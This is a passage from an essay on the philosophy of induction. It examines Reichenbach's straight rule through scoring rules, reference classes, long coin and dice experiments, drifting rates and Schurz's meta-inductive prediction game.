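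Which rule is best also depends on how we measure error. An error of 0.02 matters little for a coin but would be serious for a death rate of 3%. If we divide each squared error by p(1 − p), the straight rule's average loss is 1/n for every p, and no other rule has a smaller maximum average loss. With this measure, the straight rule is also the best on average for someone who initially considers all values of p equally likely. Laplace derived a different rule from the same assumption, so people with the same beliefs about a coin can use different rules because they weigh errors differently.

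### Estimates of zero and one

Comparing average errors doesn't show how the straight rule behaves in its most awkward cases. After a single observation, the rule always gives 0 or 1. It gives probability zero to an event that nobody has seen, just as it gives probability 1 after three successes in three trials, which Carnap complained about.

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives probability q to the outcome that occurs receives a penalty of −ln q, which is large for a confident mistake and infinite if q is zero. Suppose someone forecasts every toss with the straight rule. In the opening example of twenty tosses, which began 1, 1, 0, he gives tails a probability of 0 on the third toss, and tails comes up. This is like betting all his money on heads and losing it, and no later success can make up for the infinite penalty. The same happens in every sequence that contains both outcomes,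 when the second one first appears.

Laplace's rule never gives a probability of 0 or 1. Its penalties over the same twenty tosses total 15.08, compared with 13.76 for someone who knew in advance that 11 would be heads and forecast 0.55 every time. For any sequence of n tosses, this difference is at most ln(n + 1), which is about 3.04 for twenty tosses. The bound follows from a result of Bayes, described by Skyrms, that if all chances are equally likely beforehand, every number of successes from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

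These objections seem decisive against using m/n as a forecast when there are few cases or the event has never occurred. They are weaker against using it as an estimate. A hospital with no deaths in 400 operations can report an observed rate of 0 and add that a true rate of 0.75% would produce such a record only 5% of the time. A patient learns more from this than from Laplace's 1/402 alone. The zero is misleading by itself, for example if the hospital used it to offer unlimited odds against a death.

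### An estimate is not a betting rate

An estimate is a single number chosen to be close to an unknown one. A betting rate is the price at which someone will take either side of a bet, so it has to allow for the ways the estimate could be wrong. Skyrms's objection about staking a fortune on a limiting frequency of 0.6 shows the problem with using an estimate as a betting rate.

The problem also affects bets on finite sequences. Skyrms reports that Laplace thought it essential to warn readers about predicting many trials from few. Laplace assumed that all values of the chance of heads are equally likely before any tosses. On that assumption, six heads in ten tosses give the next toss a probability of 7/12, or 0.583, so treating 0.6 as the known chance does little harm. The harm is much greater for predictions about the next thousand tosses. The probability of fewer than 500 heads is about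 27% on Laplace's assumption, but less than one in ten billion if the chance is known to be 0.6. Someone who took the posit of 0.6 literally would give odds of ten billion to one against something that could easily happen.

Distinguishing an estimate of a chance from a betting rate also answers Carnap. Suppose a person considers all chances of heads equally likely before the first toss, and judges estimates by squared error divided by p(1 − p), where p is the true chance. After three heads in three tosses, her best estimate of p is 1, because any lower estimate has infinite expected loss. Her betting rate for heads on the next toss is 0.8. She can consistently hold both numbers, because her best estimate of the chance need not equal her betting rate.

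Reichenbach can use this reply only in part, because the betting rate of 0.8 depends on starting probabilities, which he did without. Intervals need fewer assumptions. For six heads in ten tosses, Wilson's method gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.83, so someone could buy bets on heads at prices below 0.31, sell them above 0.83 and refuse them in between. But the method assumes independent trials with a constant chance of heads, which is also more than Reichenbach allowed himself. A statistician with a model can therefore give this reply, but it doesn't justify any stake on a blind posit.

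### Which cases to count

All of this assumes we know which cases to count. Suppose that 9,000 of 100,000 patients had complications after an operation, including 3 of the 12 who had a certain rare illness. A surgeon estimating the risk for a new patient with that illness gets 9% from the broad reference class and 25% from the narrow one. The standard errors are about 0.0009 and 0.125, so the broad figure is nearly 140 times as precise, but it may estimate the wrong probability for this patient.

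Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics. He thought a physician would know which class that was. He thought choosing a class for political events was difficult because people know so little about the statistical laws of politics.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, gives a reason for preferring narrow classes. A forecaster must give the same probability r to everyone he cannot tell apart. If a share f of those people have complications, the average squared error of his forecasts is

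(r − f)² + f(1 − f),

which is smallest at r = f. Thorn proves that the same holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. So if the rate for patients with the rare illness really is 25%, telling them 9% adds 0.16², or about 0.026, to the average squared error.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the frequencies exactly, but the surgeon has only twelve cases. Wilson's interval for 3 in 12 runs from about 9% to 53%. Even if the illness made no difference, three or more of twelve patients would have complications about 9% of the time. Whether the surgeon should use the narrow class depends on the true rate q in it. The broad figure of 9%, based on a hundred thousand cases, has a squared error of (q − 0.09)², while the narrow figure has a mean squared error of q(1 − q)/12. The narrow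 figure is therefore more accurate on average if q is above about 21% or below about 4%, and the surgeon does better to ignore the illness if q is between those values.

Reichenbach's advice gives no way to locate this boundary, because "reliable" does not say how large a sample has to be, and the answer depends on how different the narrow class is. It also forces a choice of one class when both hold information. His own method of correcting one count with another does better. Suppose that in comparable groups of patients with rare illnesses, complication rates typically differ from 9% by about six percentage points. The best weighted average then treats the broad record as about 22 imaginary cases with a rate of 9%:

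(3 + 0.09 × 22)/(12 + 22) = 0.146.

The surgeon would estimate about 15%. With 300 complications among 1,200 such patients, the same formula gives 24.7%, so the broad class has less influence as the narrow record grows. This is the urn calculation again, with groups of patients as the urns. It seems the most sensible treatment, but the surgeon still has to decide which groups are comparable, which is a choice of reference class at a higher level.

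Thorn tries to avoid this choice by treating the narrow class as one of the many subsets of the broad class that have its size. Nearly all large subsets have rates very close to the broad class's rate. For example, about 95% of the possible sets of 1,000 patients from the 100,000 have rates between 7.2% and 10.8%. But doctors single out groups such as smokers or diabetics because they expect them to differ, so a random subset is a poor guide to such a group.

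### Classes that overlap

Often neither reference class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a legal example that goes back to Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have paid. Ten of those attending are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether we treat him as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian.

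In this version, we can deduce that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return. The common view, following Reichenbach, is that two conflicting reference classes allow no inference without data on their overlap. Thorn argues in a later paper that an informative conclusion is often possible, and the rodeo is an extreme case that supports him. When the counts constrain each other less tightly, he needs further assumptions about the overlap.

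Schurz defends Reichenbach's principle, but Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that it faces formidable problems. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case ‘Probabilities’*, says that perhaps the most difficult problem for Reichenbach's theory is assigning a single event to the right class. He adds that the right class for predicting an event may differ from the right class for explaining it. A surgeon predicting whether a patient will survive can use only what she knows before the operation, while an explanation of the patient's death may rely on something the autopsy revealed.

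### One patient or many

Even with the right reference class, a frequency of 15% describes a group, but the patient has only one operation. Reichenbach answered that people make many posits in their lives, and that always betting on the more probable outcome will produce more successes than failures overall, even if the posits concern different kinds of events.

Hoeffding's bound partly supports Reichenbach's appeal to mixed sequences, since it allows each trial to have its own chance. Over a thousand independent bets of any kind, there is at least a 98.6% probability that the share won will be within 0.05 of the average chance of winning. But this result concerns the number of bets won, and the bets people make in life vary greatly in size. Suppose someone makes a thousand bets of $1 and one of $1,000. Hoeffding's bound weights each bet by the square of its size, so the bound on the total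 amount won is no tighter than it would be for four bets of $500. An operation is usually like the $1,000 bet. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* judged Reichenbach's appeal to mixed sequences fundamentally unsatisfactory, and unequal stakes are a good reason to agree.

An institution that makes thousands of forecasts is in a better position. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that predicts which patients will return within twelve weeks, using two statistical models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about many patients. The patients on whom they disagree form a reference class. Suppose one model gives 2,000 of them an average probability of 30%, the other gives them 10%, and 360 return. The observed frequency is 18%, so both models are wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct each of them. It can repeat this as long as the models still differ substantially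 on a sizeable group. When the process ends, the two models must therefore agree about most patients.

The correction applies the straight rule to a class of patients chosen because the models disagree about them. It works only if the class is large enough, by Hoeffding's bound, to give a reliable estimate, and if future patients resemble past ones. Roth and Tolbert concede that the choice of class remains open for a patient on whom the models still disagree and who belongs to no group large enough to test.

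## What long recorded sequences show

If the trials are independent and the chance is constant, error bounds give how far the observed frequency is likely to be from that chance. A few people have recorded sequences long enough to compare with these bounds.

John Kerrich, a South African mathematician, was visiting Copenhagen in 1940 when Germany invaded Denmark. He spent the rest of the war in an internment camp, where he tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. The blog post *graphs of day 24* (2012) reproduces his running totals at 28 sample sizes. The table gives six of these totals and, for each sample size n, the standard deviation of the frequency of heads in independent tosses of a fair coin, 0.5/√n.

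| Tosses | Heads | Frequency | Distance from 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.400 | −0.100 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.440 | −0.060 | 0.050 |
| 700 | 368 | 0.526 | +0.026 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 502 | 0.502 | +0.002 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 2,533 | 0.507 | +0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 5,067 | 0.507 | +0.007 | 0.005 |

The frequency of heads was within 1.4 standard deviations of 1/2 at all 28 sample sizes. It was closer to 1/2 after 1,000 tosses than after 10,000, which the bounds allow because they limit the probable error but don't imply that the actual error shrinks steadily. Between those two points, the number of heads in excess of half the tosses grew from 2 to 67. Both a fair coin and a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads typically produce results like these, and 10,000 tosses aren't enough to distinguish them.

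### Biases that symmetry misses

The symmetry of a die suggests that a five or six should come up a third of the time. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon tested this by casting twelve dice 26,306 times. Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, reported 106,602 fives and sixes, where symmetry predicts 105,224. The frequency was 0.3377 instead of 0.3333, an excess of about 5.2 standard deviations. Pearson also examined how many of the twelve dice showed a five or six in each cast, and put the odds against such large deviations at 62,499 to 1 if the dice were fair. If the chance was 0.3377, the counts would differ from their expected values by at least as much as they did about one time in eight.

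Dice land with the five or the six on top slightly more often than the other faces. According to Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, this is because makers cut the pips out of the faces, and the five and the six lose the most material.

This favours counting, but only over a long sequence. If the true rate is 0.3377, the symmetry estimate of 1/3 is always wrong by 0.0044, and the straight rule's standard error falls below that only after about 11,700 throws of a single die. Until then, assuming that the faces are alike would typically give the better estimate.

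Some objects are less symmetrical. Campbell and Dolan (2020), in *Dice Questions Answered*, rolled 23 twenty-sided dice 3,000 times each, and 17 of them failed a test of fairness. Uneven dimensions seemed to matter more than uneven density. In their simulations, the test needed about 350 rolls to have a 50% chance of detecting a very unfair die, and about 1,750 for a nearly fair one. Kerrich also tossed a wooden disc coated with lead on one side, which landed wooden side up 679 times in 1,000. Without symmetry to rely on, we can still estimate the probability of wooden side up directly from the observed frequency, as 0.679.

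The way people toss a coin can introduce a bias even though its two faces are nearly identical. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that a tossed coin wobbles and so spends more of its flight with the starting side up. They predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time. Kerrich's tosses can't test this because nobody recorded the starting side. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku later made 20,000 tosses each. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads, while Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails. These results were ambiguous evidence for the prediction.

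Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, collected far more data. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping 44 types of coin and catching them in the hand. In 350,757 flips, the coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. That is about 2,700 more than half, a difference of nine standard deviations. Heads came up 175,421 times, only 43 more than half.

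Each flip started from the side the last one had landed on, so the results form a two-state chain like the one used earlier, with a probability of about 0.508 of staying in the same state instead of 0.9. Someone who applies the straight rule to heads gets 0.5001 and misses the bias. To find it, one has to count the flips that started heads up separately from those that started tails up, and people thought to do this only because of the physical model. Betting a dollar on the starting side at even odds gains about 1.5 cents per flip on average.

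The participants knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced the results. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because of the video recordings. The 50.8% figure also depends on who flipped the coins. Individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and leaving out the four people above 53% lowers the overall rate to 50.6%.

### Rates that change

Bartoš and colleagues also divided the flips into successive thousands and found that most people's same-side rate fell at first. They estimate from their model that the average was 51.5% for the first flip and that about 10,000 flips, or ten hours, might be enough to remove nearly all of the bias. The rate may have fallen because practice made people's tosses less wobbly, or because they grew tired or less attentive. Among the three people who flipped the most, one person's rate went up and down, another's fell and then levelled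 off, and the third's held steady before falling. The pooled rate of 50.8% is therefore a poor forecast for a practised tosser.

Medical rates can change much faster. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at a maternity clinic in Vienna, had its doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution from May 1847. His yearly figures for mothers who died there show the effect:

| Period | Births | Deaths | Death rate | Straight rule's estimate at the end |
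|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 20,042 | 1,989 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 1847 | 3,490 | 176 | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 1848 | 3,556 | 45 | 1.3% | 8.2% |

The straight rule would have given a mother entering the clinic at the end of 1848 an estimate more than six times the latest rate, because it gives each of the 20,042 births before the change the same weight as each birth after it.

The table also shows why the running frequency detects drift poorly. It averages in all the earlier cases, so a sudden fall in the rate looks like a gradual decline. Comparing the first half of a record with the second works better. Kerrich's coin gave 2,533 heads in the first 5,000 tosses and 2,534 in the second. The difference between two such halves has a standard deviation of 50, so agreement this close is partly luck. The comparison would also miss a rate that rose and then fell by the same amount within each half.

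A moving window, which is a stretch of fixed length that slides along the record, can catch such changes because the frequency inside it depends only on the cases it covers. In successive stretches of 1,000 tosses, Kerrich got 502, 511, 497, 519, 504, 476, 507, 518, 504 and 529 heads. The standard deviation of these counts is 14.4, close to the 15.8 expected for independent tosses of a fair coin, so there is no sign of drift. Even the high last count is unremarkable, since ten such stretches with a fair coin would include at least one count at least as far from 500 about half the time.

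However, the frequency in a block of 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of 0.016, about twice the average same-side bias, so a drift in that bias is hard to detect in one person's record. Bartoš and colleagues could see the average trend because they combined the corresponding blocks from many people.

### Averages that stop improving

The averages of some physical measurements do not settle, however long the measurements continue. Gorban' (2014), in *Phenomenon of statistical stability*, reports experiments suggesting that real processes are in general statistically unstable, although this becomes significant only over long observation intervals. Studies of city mains voltage over three days, the Earth's magnetic field over 13 years, and temperatures in Kyiv and Moscow over 150 years found only a limited range of stability in each. In *Why the measurement precision of real physical variables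 is limited*, Gorban' argues that this failure to converge is a key reason why repeating a measurement cannot make it arbitrarily precise.

Low-frequency noise is one way this happens. Averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error by a factor of ten if the errors are independent. In flicker noise, which affects most electronic devices, fluctuations with periods between one and two hours have as much power as those with periods between one and two seconds. Averaging for a minute removes most of the fluctuations much faster than a minute but leaves the slower ones. In pure flicker noise, the typical difference between one hour's average and the next is as large as that between one minute's average and the next.

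Khrennikov (2014), however, in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)*, reports being unable to find experimental data that violate statistical stabilisation. The two positions may be less opposed than they look, because Khrennikov is interested in the frequencies of repeatable events, while many of Gorban's cases are quantities that people monitor as conditions change. Drift in a city's climate, for example, is unsurprising. Gorban's evidence does count against assuming that everything unpredictable has a stable average. Kolmogorov had already warned, in a passage quoted in *On regularities of mass random phenomena* (2012), that there is in general no reason to expect unpredictable phenomena to obey probabilistic laws.

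The claim that real processes in general are unstable is harder to establish, because it is an induction from the processes people have examined. A finite record also cannot prove that an average has no limit, since the average might settle later.

### Counting only recent cases

The obvious remedy for drift is to count only the last w cases. When a new result x_n arrives, the oldest one in the window drops out:

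new estimate = old estimate + (x_n − x_(n−w))/w

If the estimate uses only the last w cases, the influence of a new case stays at 1/w instead of shrinking as the record grows, so the estimate can follow a changing rate. At the end of 1848, a window of the last 3,556 births would have given an estimated maternal death rate of 1.3% for Semmelweis's clinic.

Choosing w involves a compromise between two errors. Suppose the chance of an event is near 1/2 and moves up or down by 0.001 at random after each case. If we estimate its present value from the last w cases, the sampling error has a variance of about 0.25/w, which shrinks as w grows. The error from using outdated cases has a variance of about 0.001² × w/3, which grows with w.

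| Window | Sampling error | Error from drift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The best window here is about 870 cases, and including more makes the estimate worse. But finding the best window requires knowing how fast the chance changes, which can be estimated only roughly from the record.

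A fixed window also gives up the property on which Reichenbach's defence rests, that the estimate converges to the limiting frequency whenever there is one. With a fair coin and a window of 1,000, the standard deviation of the estimate stays at 0.016 however long the tossing continues. Letting the window grow doesn't always restore convergence. If the rule counts the last √n cases, a sequence could contain 1,000 ones in a row just before case 1,000,000, then 10,000 in a row just before case 100,000,000, and so on. These runs are too rare to affect the limiting frequency, but the estimate jumps to 1 each time. A window that always covers the same share of the record, like the earlier rule that counts only the last half, does converge whenever there is a limit, but it responds more and more slowly to change as the record grows.

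How much of the record to use depends on the aim. Someone who wants the limiting frequency can use all of it or a fixed share. A doctor advising her next patient usually wants the present rate. If that rate may be drifting, a fixed window can work better for her, even though it isn't a convergent rule.

### From past stability to future stability

The coin and dice records are good evidence that frequencies in some kinds of process settle over the stretches people have observed, which is what Reichenbach meant by a practical limit. No finite record can establish a limit in the mathematical sense. Kerrich's 10,000 tosses don't even rule out small changes in the probability of heads during the experiment. A shift of 0.01 between the two halves would have been only one standard deviation of the difference between their frequencies, so he could easily have missed it.

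The records are also not a fair sample of the world. People toss a coin for days because they already expect its frequency to be stable. Khrennikov suspects that human senses, too, formed to recognise only statistically repeatable phenomena, and that people design their measuring devices to match. If so, unstable processes may be more common in the world than they are in the records.

Even a perfect sample would not justify the straight rule. Suppose that 99 of 100 long coin records stayed stable to the end, and someone concludes that about 99% of future ones will too. That person is using the frequency among observed records to estimate the frequency among unobserved ones, which applies the straight rule to records instead of tosses. Justifying the rule this way is circular, as Hume argued about induction, and longer records would not remove the circularity.

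Circular support of this kind is also too easy to get, because someone who follows the counter-inductive method, expecting whatever has been rarer so far, can defend it the same way. The method has usually failed, so by its own rule it should succeed next time. Someone who already trusts induction can still learn from the records, for instance that m/n deserves more confidence for a coin than for the death rate in a maternity ward.

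## Using the rule on the track records of prediction methods

Past success can't justify the straight rule without circularity. But someone who already uses the rule can apply it to its own results and find out where it fails. Reichenbach expected this to happen often, and wrote that the inductive principle may lead to "its own supersession". He called the procedure concatenated induction, which uses counts at one level to correct counts at the level below.

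In his carbon example, each substance has a row of results, with the temperature rising from left to right. In simplified form, with S for solid and L for liquid:

| Substance | Results as the temperature rises | Posit from the row alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | S S L L L L | liquid at every higher temperature |
| Iron | S S S S L L | liquid at every higher temperature |
| Carbon | S S S S S S | solid at every higher temperature |

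Suppose there are 50 such rows, and carbon's is the only one without an L. In carbon's row, the frequency of "liquid" is 0. Across all the rows, 49 of the 50 substances melt, so the straight rule estimates that 98% of substances do. Reichenbach used this second-level frequency as the weight of the first-level posits. "It melts at some temperature" gets a weight of 0.98 and "it never melts" gets 0.02, so the chemist now posits that carbon melts.

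The second count gives a weight to each of the fifty posits, which were all blind before it. The 0.98 is itself a blind posit, as is the last step in any such chain.

Carbon is not a typical member of the fifty, since it stayed solid at temperatures that melted the others. A better count would take only substances that were still solid at some high temperature and record how many melted when heated further. Iron is solid at 1,500 °C, platinum at 1,700 °C and tungsten at 3,400 °C, and all three melt with a little more heat. So the fact that a substance hasn't melted yet is poor evidence that it never will. The chemists turned out to be right about carbon, though graphite melts only at roughly a hundred times ordinary pressure. At ordinary pressure, it turns straight into gas at about 3,600 °C.

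Reichenbach considered the objection that chemists do more than count, because atomic theory explains why heat breaks up a solid. He agreed that the theory matters, but held that people learned it by induction too, so it adds more rows to the lattice rather than a different kind of inference.

The straight rule can be applied to a prediction method by recording each of its forecasts as a hit or a miss. In *The Theory of Probability*, Reichenbach admitted that the rule need not be the best way to approach a limit, but said that people can use it to find better ways. His answer to the clairvoyant objection relied on this, but it did not prove that someone who finds a good forecaster can predict as well as the forecaster does.

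### Copying the last winner

Briesen shows that the obvious way to use track records, copying whichever method was right last time, can give a wrong forecast in every round after the first. This happens when two methods always disagree and take turns being right. In the table, A always forecasts 1, B always forecasts 0, and the events alternate between 1 and 0.

| Round | Event | A | B | Copier of the last winner | Weighted combiner |
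|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

A and B are each right half the time. The copier is wrong in every round from the second on, because whichever method was right in one round is always wrong in the next. The last column shows a method that blends the two forecasts, which does poorly at first and then improves.

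### The prediction game

Schurz developed that method from results in machine learning and calls it meta-induction. He studies it in a prediction game where, in each round, every method in a finite pool forecasts the next event. Forecasts and events are both numbers from 0 to 1. The meta-inductive method, called the "combiner" here, has access to the other methods' forecasts before making its own. A method's score is 1 minus its loss, which is the distance between its forecast and the event. If rain counts as 1 and it rains, a method that forecast 0.7 scores 0.7. A method's success rate after n rounds is its average score.

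A method's attractivity is its success rate minus the combiner's. The combiner averages the forecasts in proportion to attractivity and ignores any method that isn't ahead of it:

combined forecast = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_K f_K) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

Here K is the number of methods, f_i is the forecast of method i, and a_i is that method's attractivity, or 0 if the attractivity is negative. When every a_i is 0, as in the first round, the combiner can use a plain average of the forecasts.

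The optimality theorem then holds for any sequence of events, with or without limiting frequencies. After every number of rounds n,

combiner's success rate ≥ best success rate in the pool − √(K/n).

With 4 methods and 10,000 rounds, the combiner's success rate is at most 0.02 below that of the best method. This maximum gap approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

The proof is short. Let R_i be method i's total score minus the combiner's, so that R_i = n·a_i while the method is ahead. In each round R_i changes by some d_i between −1 and 1, the combiner's loss minus the method's. The loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses, a property called convexity. Given how the combiner sets its weights, it follows that the sum of R_i·d_i over the methods ahead of it is never positive. Now consider the sum of the squares of all the positive leads. One round adds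 at most

2·(sum of R_i·d_i) + (sum of d_i²) ≤ 0 + K.

After n rounds the sum is therefore at most Kn, so no single lead exceeds √(Kn). Dividing by n gives √(K/n).

In the alternating example, the combiner's success rate is about 0.45 after 100 rounds and 0.495 after 10,000, against 0.5 for A and B.

When the pool is large, weights that grow exponentially with each method's total score work better. For K methods and n rounds, Schurz gives a maximum shortfall of about 1.78·√(ln K/n) with these weights. Over 10,000 rounds, this is still about 0.02 for 4 methods, but for 1,000 methods it is 0.047, compared with 0.32 from √(K/n).

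Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that, with logarithmic scoring, the combiner can use Bayes's theorem. It gives each of the K methods a starting weight of 1/K and, after each outcome, multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method gave to the outcome. The combiner's probability for the whole record is then at least 1/K times any single method's. Its total penalty therefore exceeds the best method's by at most ln K, which is 1.39 for four methods, however long the game lasts.

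These guarantees are weak for short records. For a hospital with 400 patients and four methods of forecasting deaths, √(K/n) is 0.1, more than three times the death rate. Absolute distance is also a bad measure for rare events, because someone who thinks a patient has a 3% chance of dying minimises their expected loss by forecasting 0. Squared error removes that incentive, and the theorem also holds for it.

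The theorem requires the combiner to be able to give forecasts between 0 and 1. If it may only answer 0 or 1, an opponent who knows its rule can make it wrong every time, though either "always 0" or "always 1" would have been right at least half the time. Schurz suggests choosing at random, with the combined forecast as the probability of answering 1. Alternatively, a group of combiners can divide their answers in that proportion. Random choice works only on average, and only if the events don't respond to the draw. Dividing answers among a group doesn't help a surgeon who has one patient and must either operate or not.

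### Pools without end

The theorem covers only methods in the pool, and the pool must be finite. Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, objects that meta-induction fails against infinitely many rivals. Suppose that for every finite pattern of 0s and 1s, the pool contains a method that forecasts that pattern and then 0 forever. Whatever has happened so far, some method in the pool has a perfect record. But if each event is whichever of 0 and 1 is further from the combiner's forecast, the combiner loses at least 0.5 in every round, so its success rate is always at least 0.5 below the best in the pool.

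Schurz replies that people have limited minds and can consider only finitely many methods. This is reasonable, but Sterkenburg argues that being optimal among today's methods may not be enough, since someone could propose a better one tomorrow. According to Schurz, the theorem extends to pools that grow without limit, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with time. The pool of all patterns grows too fast, because there are 2^n patterns of length n. The list of methods people propose would presumably grow more slowly, so Arnold's objection seems to matter less for science than for a claim to beat every conceivable method.

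### The no-free-lunch challenge

The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory seem to contradict any claim that one prediction method is better than another in general. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that can be proved by counting alone. Suppose someone has seen ten results, each 0 or 1, and will see five more. Exactly 16 of the 32 possible continuations begin with 1, whatever the first ten results were. If all sequences are equally likely, every forecast has an expected loss of 1/2, whether it comes from the combiner, the straight rule or blind guessing.

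Both results hold in a game of 100 rounds whose pool contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Averaged over all sequences, the combiner and the two methods each score 1/2. But "always 0" scores 0 if every event is a 1, while the combiner never scores below 0.358, because one of the two methods must score at least 0.5 and the combiner is at most 0.142 behind it. The combiner does well on lopsided sequences, but this is offset by scores a little under 1/2 on balanced ones, such as the alternating sequence, which are far more numerous.

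Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that the challenge doesn't depend on treating all sequences as equally likely. Roughly, for any two methods, as many probability distributions over sequences favour the first as favour the second. Wolpert accepts that "free lunches" also exist, and regards meta-induction as one, arising from correlations between the errors of different methods.

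Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring the assumption that all frequencies are equally likely, as Bayes did with his table, and says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies favouring the assumption, since meta-induction isn't tied to any particular starting probabilities. Schurz is right about this, because the proof of the guarantee uses no probabilities.

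But the guarantee only compares the combiner with the pool. Someone who considers all sequences equally likely can accept the guarantee and still expect the combiner to do no better than guessing. For her, a thousand correct forecasts in a row aren't evidence about the next one, just as someone certain that a coin is fair learns nothing about the next toss from earlier ones.

### From the combiner to ordinary induction

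The theorem supports the combiner, but the aim was to justify ordinary induction, which predicts events from past events. Schurz therefore adds a second step. Scientific methods based on induction have had much better records than methods such as clairvoyance and guesswork, so the combiner gives them most of the weight. Anyone with good reason to follow the combiner then has good reason to follow these inductive methods now. This isn't circular in Hume's sense, because the support for the combiner is mathematical and only the second step appeals to past success. If astrologers had the better record, the same argument would favour astrology.

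Sterkenburg points out that giving a method the highest weight isn't the same as agreeing with it. Suppose a pool contains science and 99 rivals, and after 1,000 rounds science's success rate is 0.02 higher than that of each rival. With Schurz's exponential weights, science has about 32% of the total weight, so if all the rivals forecast the opposite, the combined forecast is closer to theirs. If science's lead is 0.1, it has practically all the weight. The second step therefore requires science to have been far more successful than its rivals, which is plausible for forecasting eclipses but much less so for forecasting share prices.

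The theorem's guarantee also covers only average performance. After 10,000 rounds, a combiner that departed from its formula on a single day would lower its success rate by at most 0.0001. Many rules therefore have nearly the same guarantee but produce different forecasts today. Briesen credits meta-induction with avoiding the problem of rival convergent rules, but it does so only in part, because the guarantee excludes a million absurd forecasts in a row while still allowing one today.

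Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises a similar difficulty about the pool of methods. Goodman's "grue" can be used to construct methods that have agreed with ordinary induction in every case so far but will disagree from tomorrow. These methods have the same track record as ordinary induction, so they get the same weight. If ordinary induction forecasts 1 for tomorrow and three such rivals forecast 0, the combined forecast is 0.25.

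Schurz would exclude grue-like rivals because they are more complex. Bakshi answers that preferring simple methods assumes something about the world, which the argument was supposed to avoid. One could reply that a starting weight needn't express a belief. Under logarithmic scoring, the total penalty of the weighted forecast exceeds that of a method with starting weight w by at most ln(1/w). Someone who gave a grue-like rival a starting weight of one in a thousand would therefore never fall more than 6.9 behind it. But someone else could give science the tiny weight and the rival the large one, and would have the same kind of guarantee. Since the guarantees hold for both choices, they don't settle which forecast to make for tomorrow.

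Bakshi also asks how to tell which methods count as ordinary induction. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using Norton's theory, on which facts about a particular field make an inference good. Bakshi finds this theory incompatible with judging methods by their track records. When Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride, known facts about crystals supported her, so the inference was good by Norton's theory. But it had no superior record that would have led a combiner to give it more weight. Sterkenburg avoids the question by letting "induction" mean scientific method as a whole, which most people can distinguish from horoscopes without defining it. That makes the second step easier to state, but the step then supports science in general and not the straight rule in particular.

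### Later forecasts and laws

Sterkenburg argues that even if the second step succeeds, it justifies following science's current forecasts but not the method itself, because science could lose its lead and the combiner would then stop favouring it. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies that every confirmed theory is in the same position, since later evidence could overturn it. This seems a fair answer. Schurz takes more seriously the complaint that the game covers only the next event, while scientists also make claims about distant cases and general laws.

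His solution is to extend the game so that methods also forecast events far in the future and past events that nobody used in designing the methods, such as ice ages. He then checks whether the combined probabilities are nearly exchangeable, so that order and date hardly matter. The pool must include the straight rule, or something close to it, and methods that always forecast a high probability for one outcome. The constant methods would reveal a change in the chance. If tornadoes will become common fifty seasons from now, the method that always gives a tornado a high probability does badly in games about the near future and well in games about the distant future.

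Schurz argues that if the probabilities stay nearly exchangeable over many varied games, nobody can in practice do as well with probabilities that treat distant cases differently. People who have to act should then use the same probabilities for those cases.

He overestimates how quickly a good method comes to dominate. He considers independent events with a chance of 0.7 and a method that misses by 0.2 in 40% of rounds. In a pool of 100 methods, he finds that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has at least 11,638 times that method's weight. But a miss of 0.2 adds only 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected squared error, while his formula adds 0.124. With 0.04, the ratio is about 19, and reaching his figure takes over 9,000 rounds. His conclusion still holds, but it requires much longer records than he suggests.

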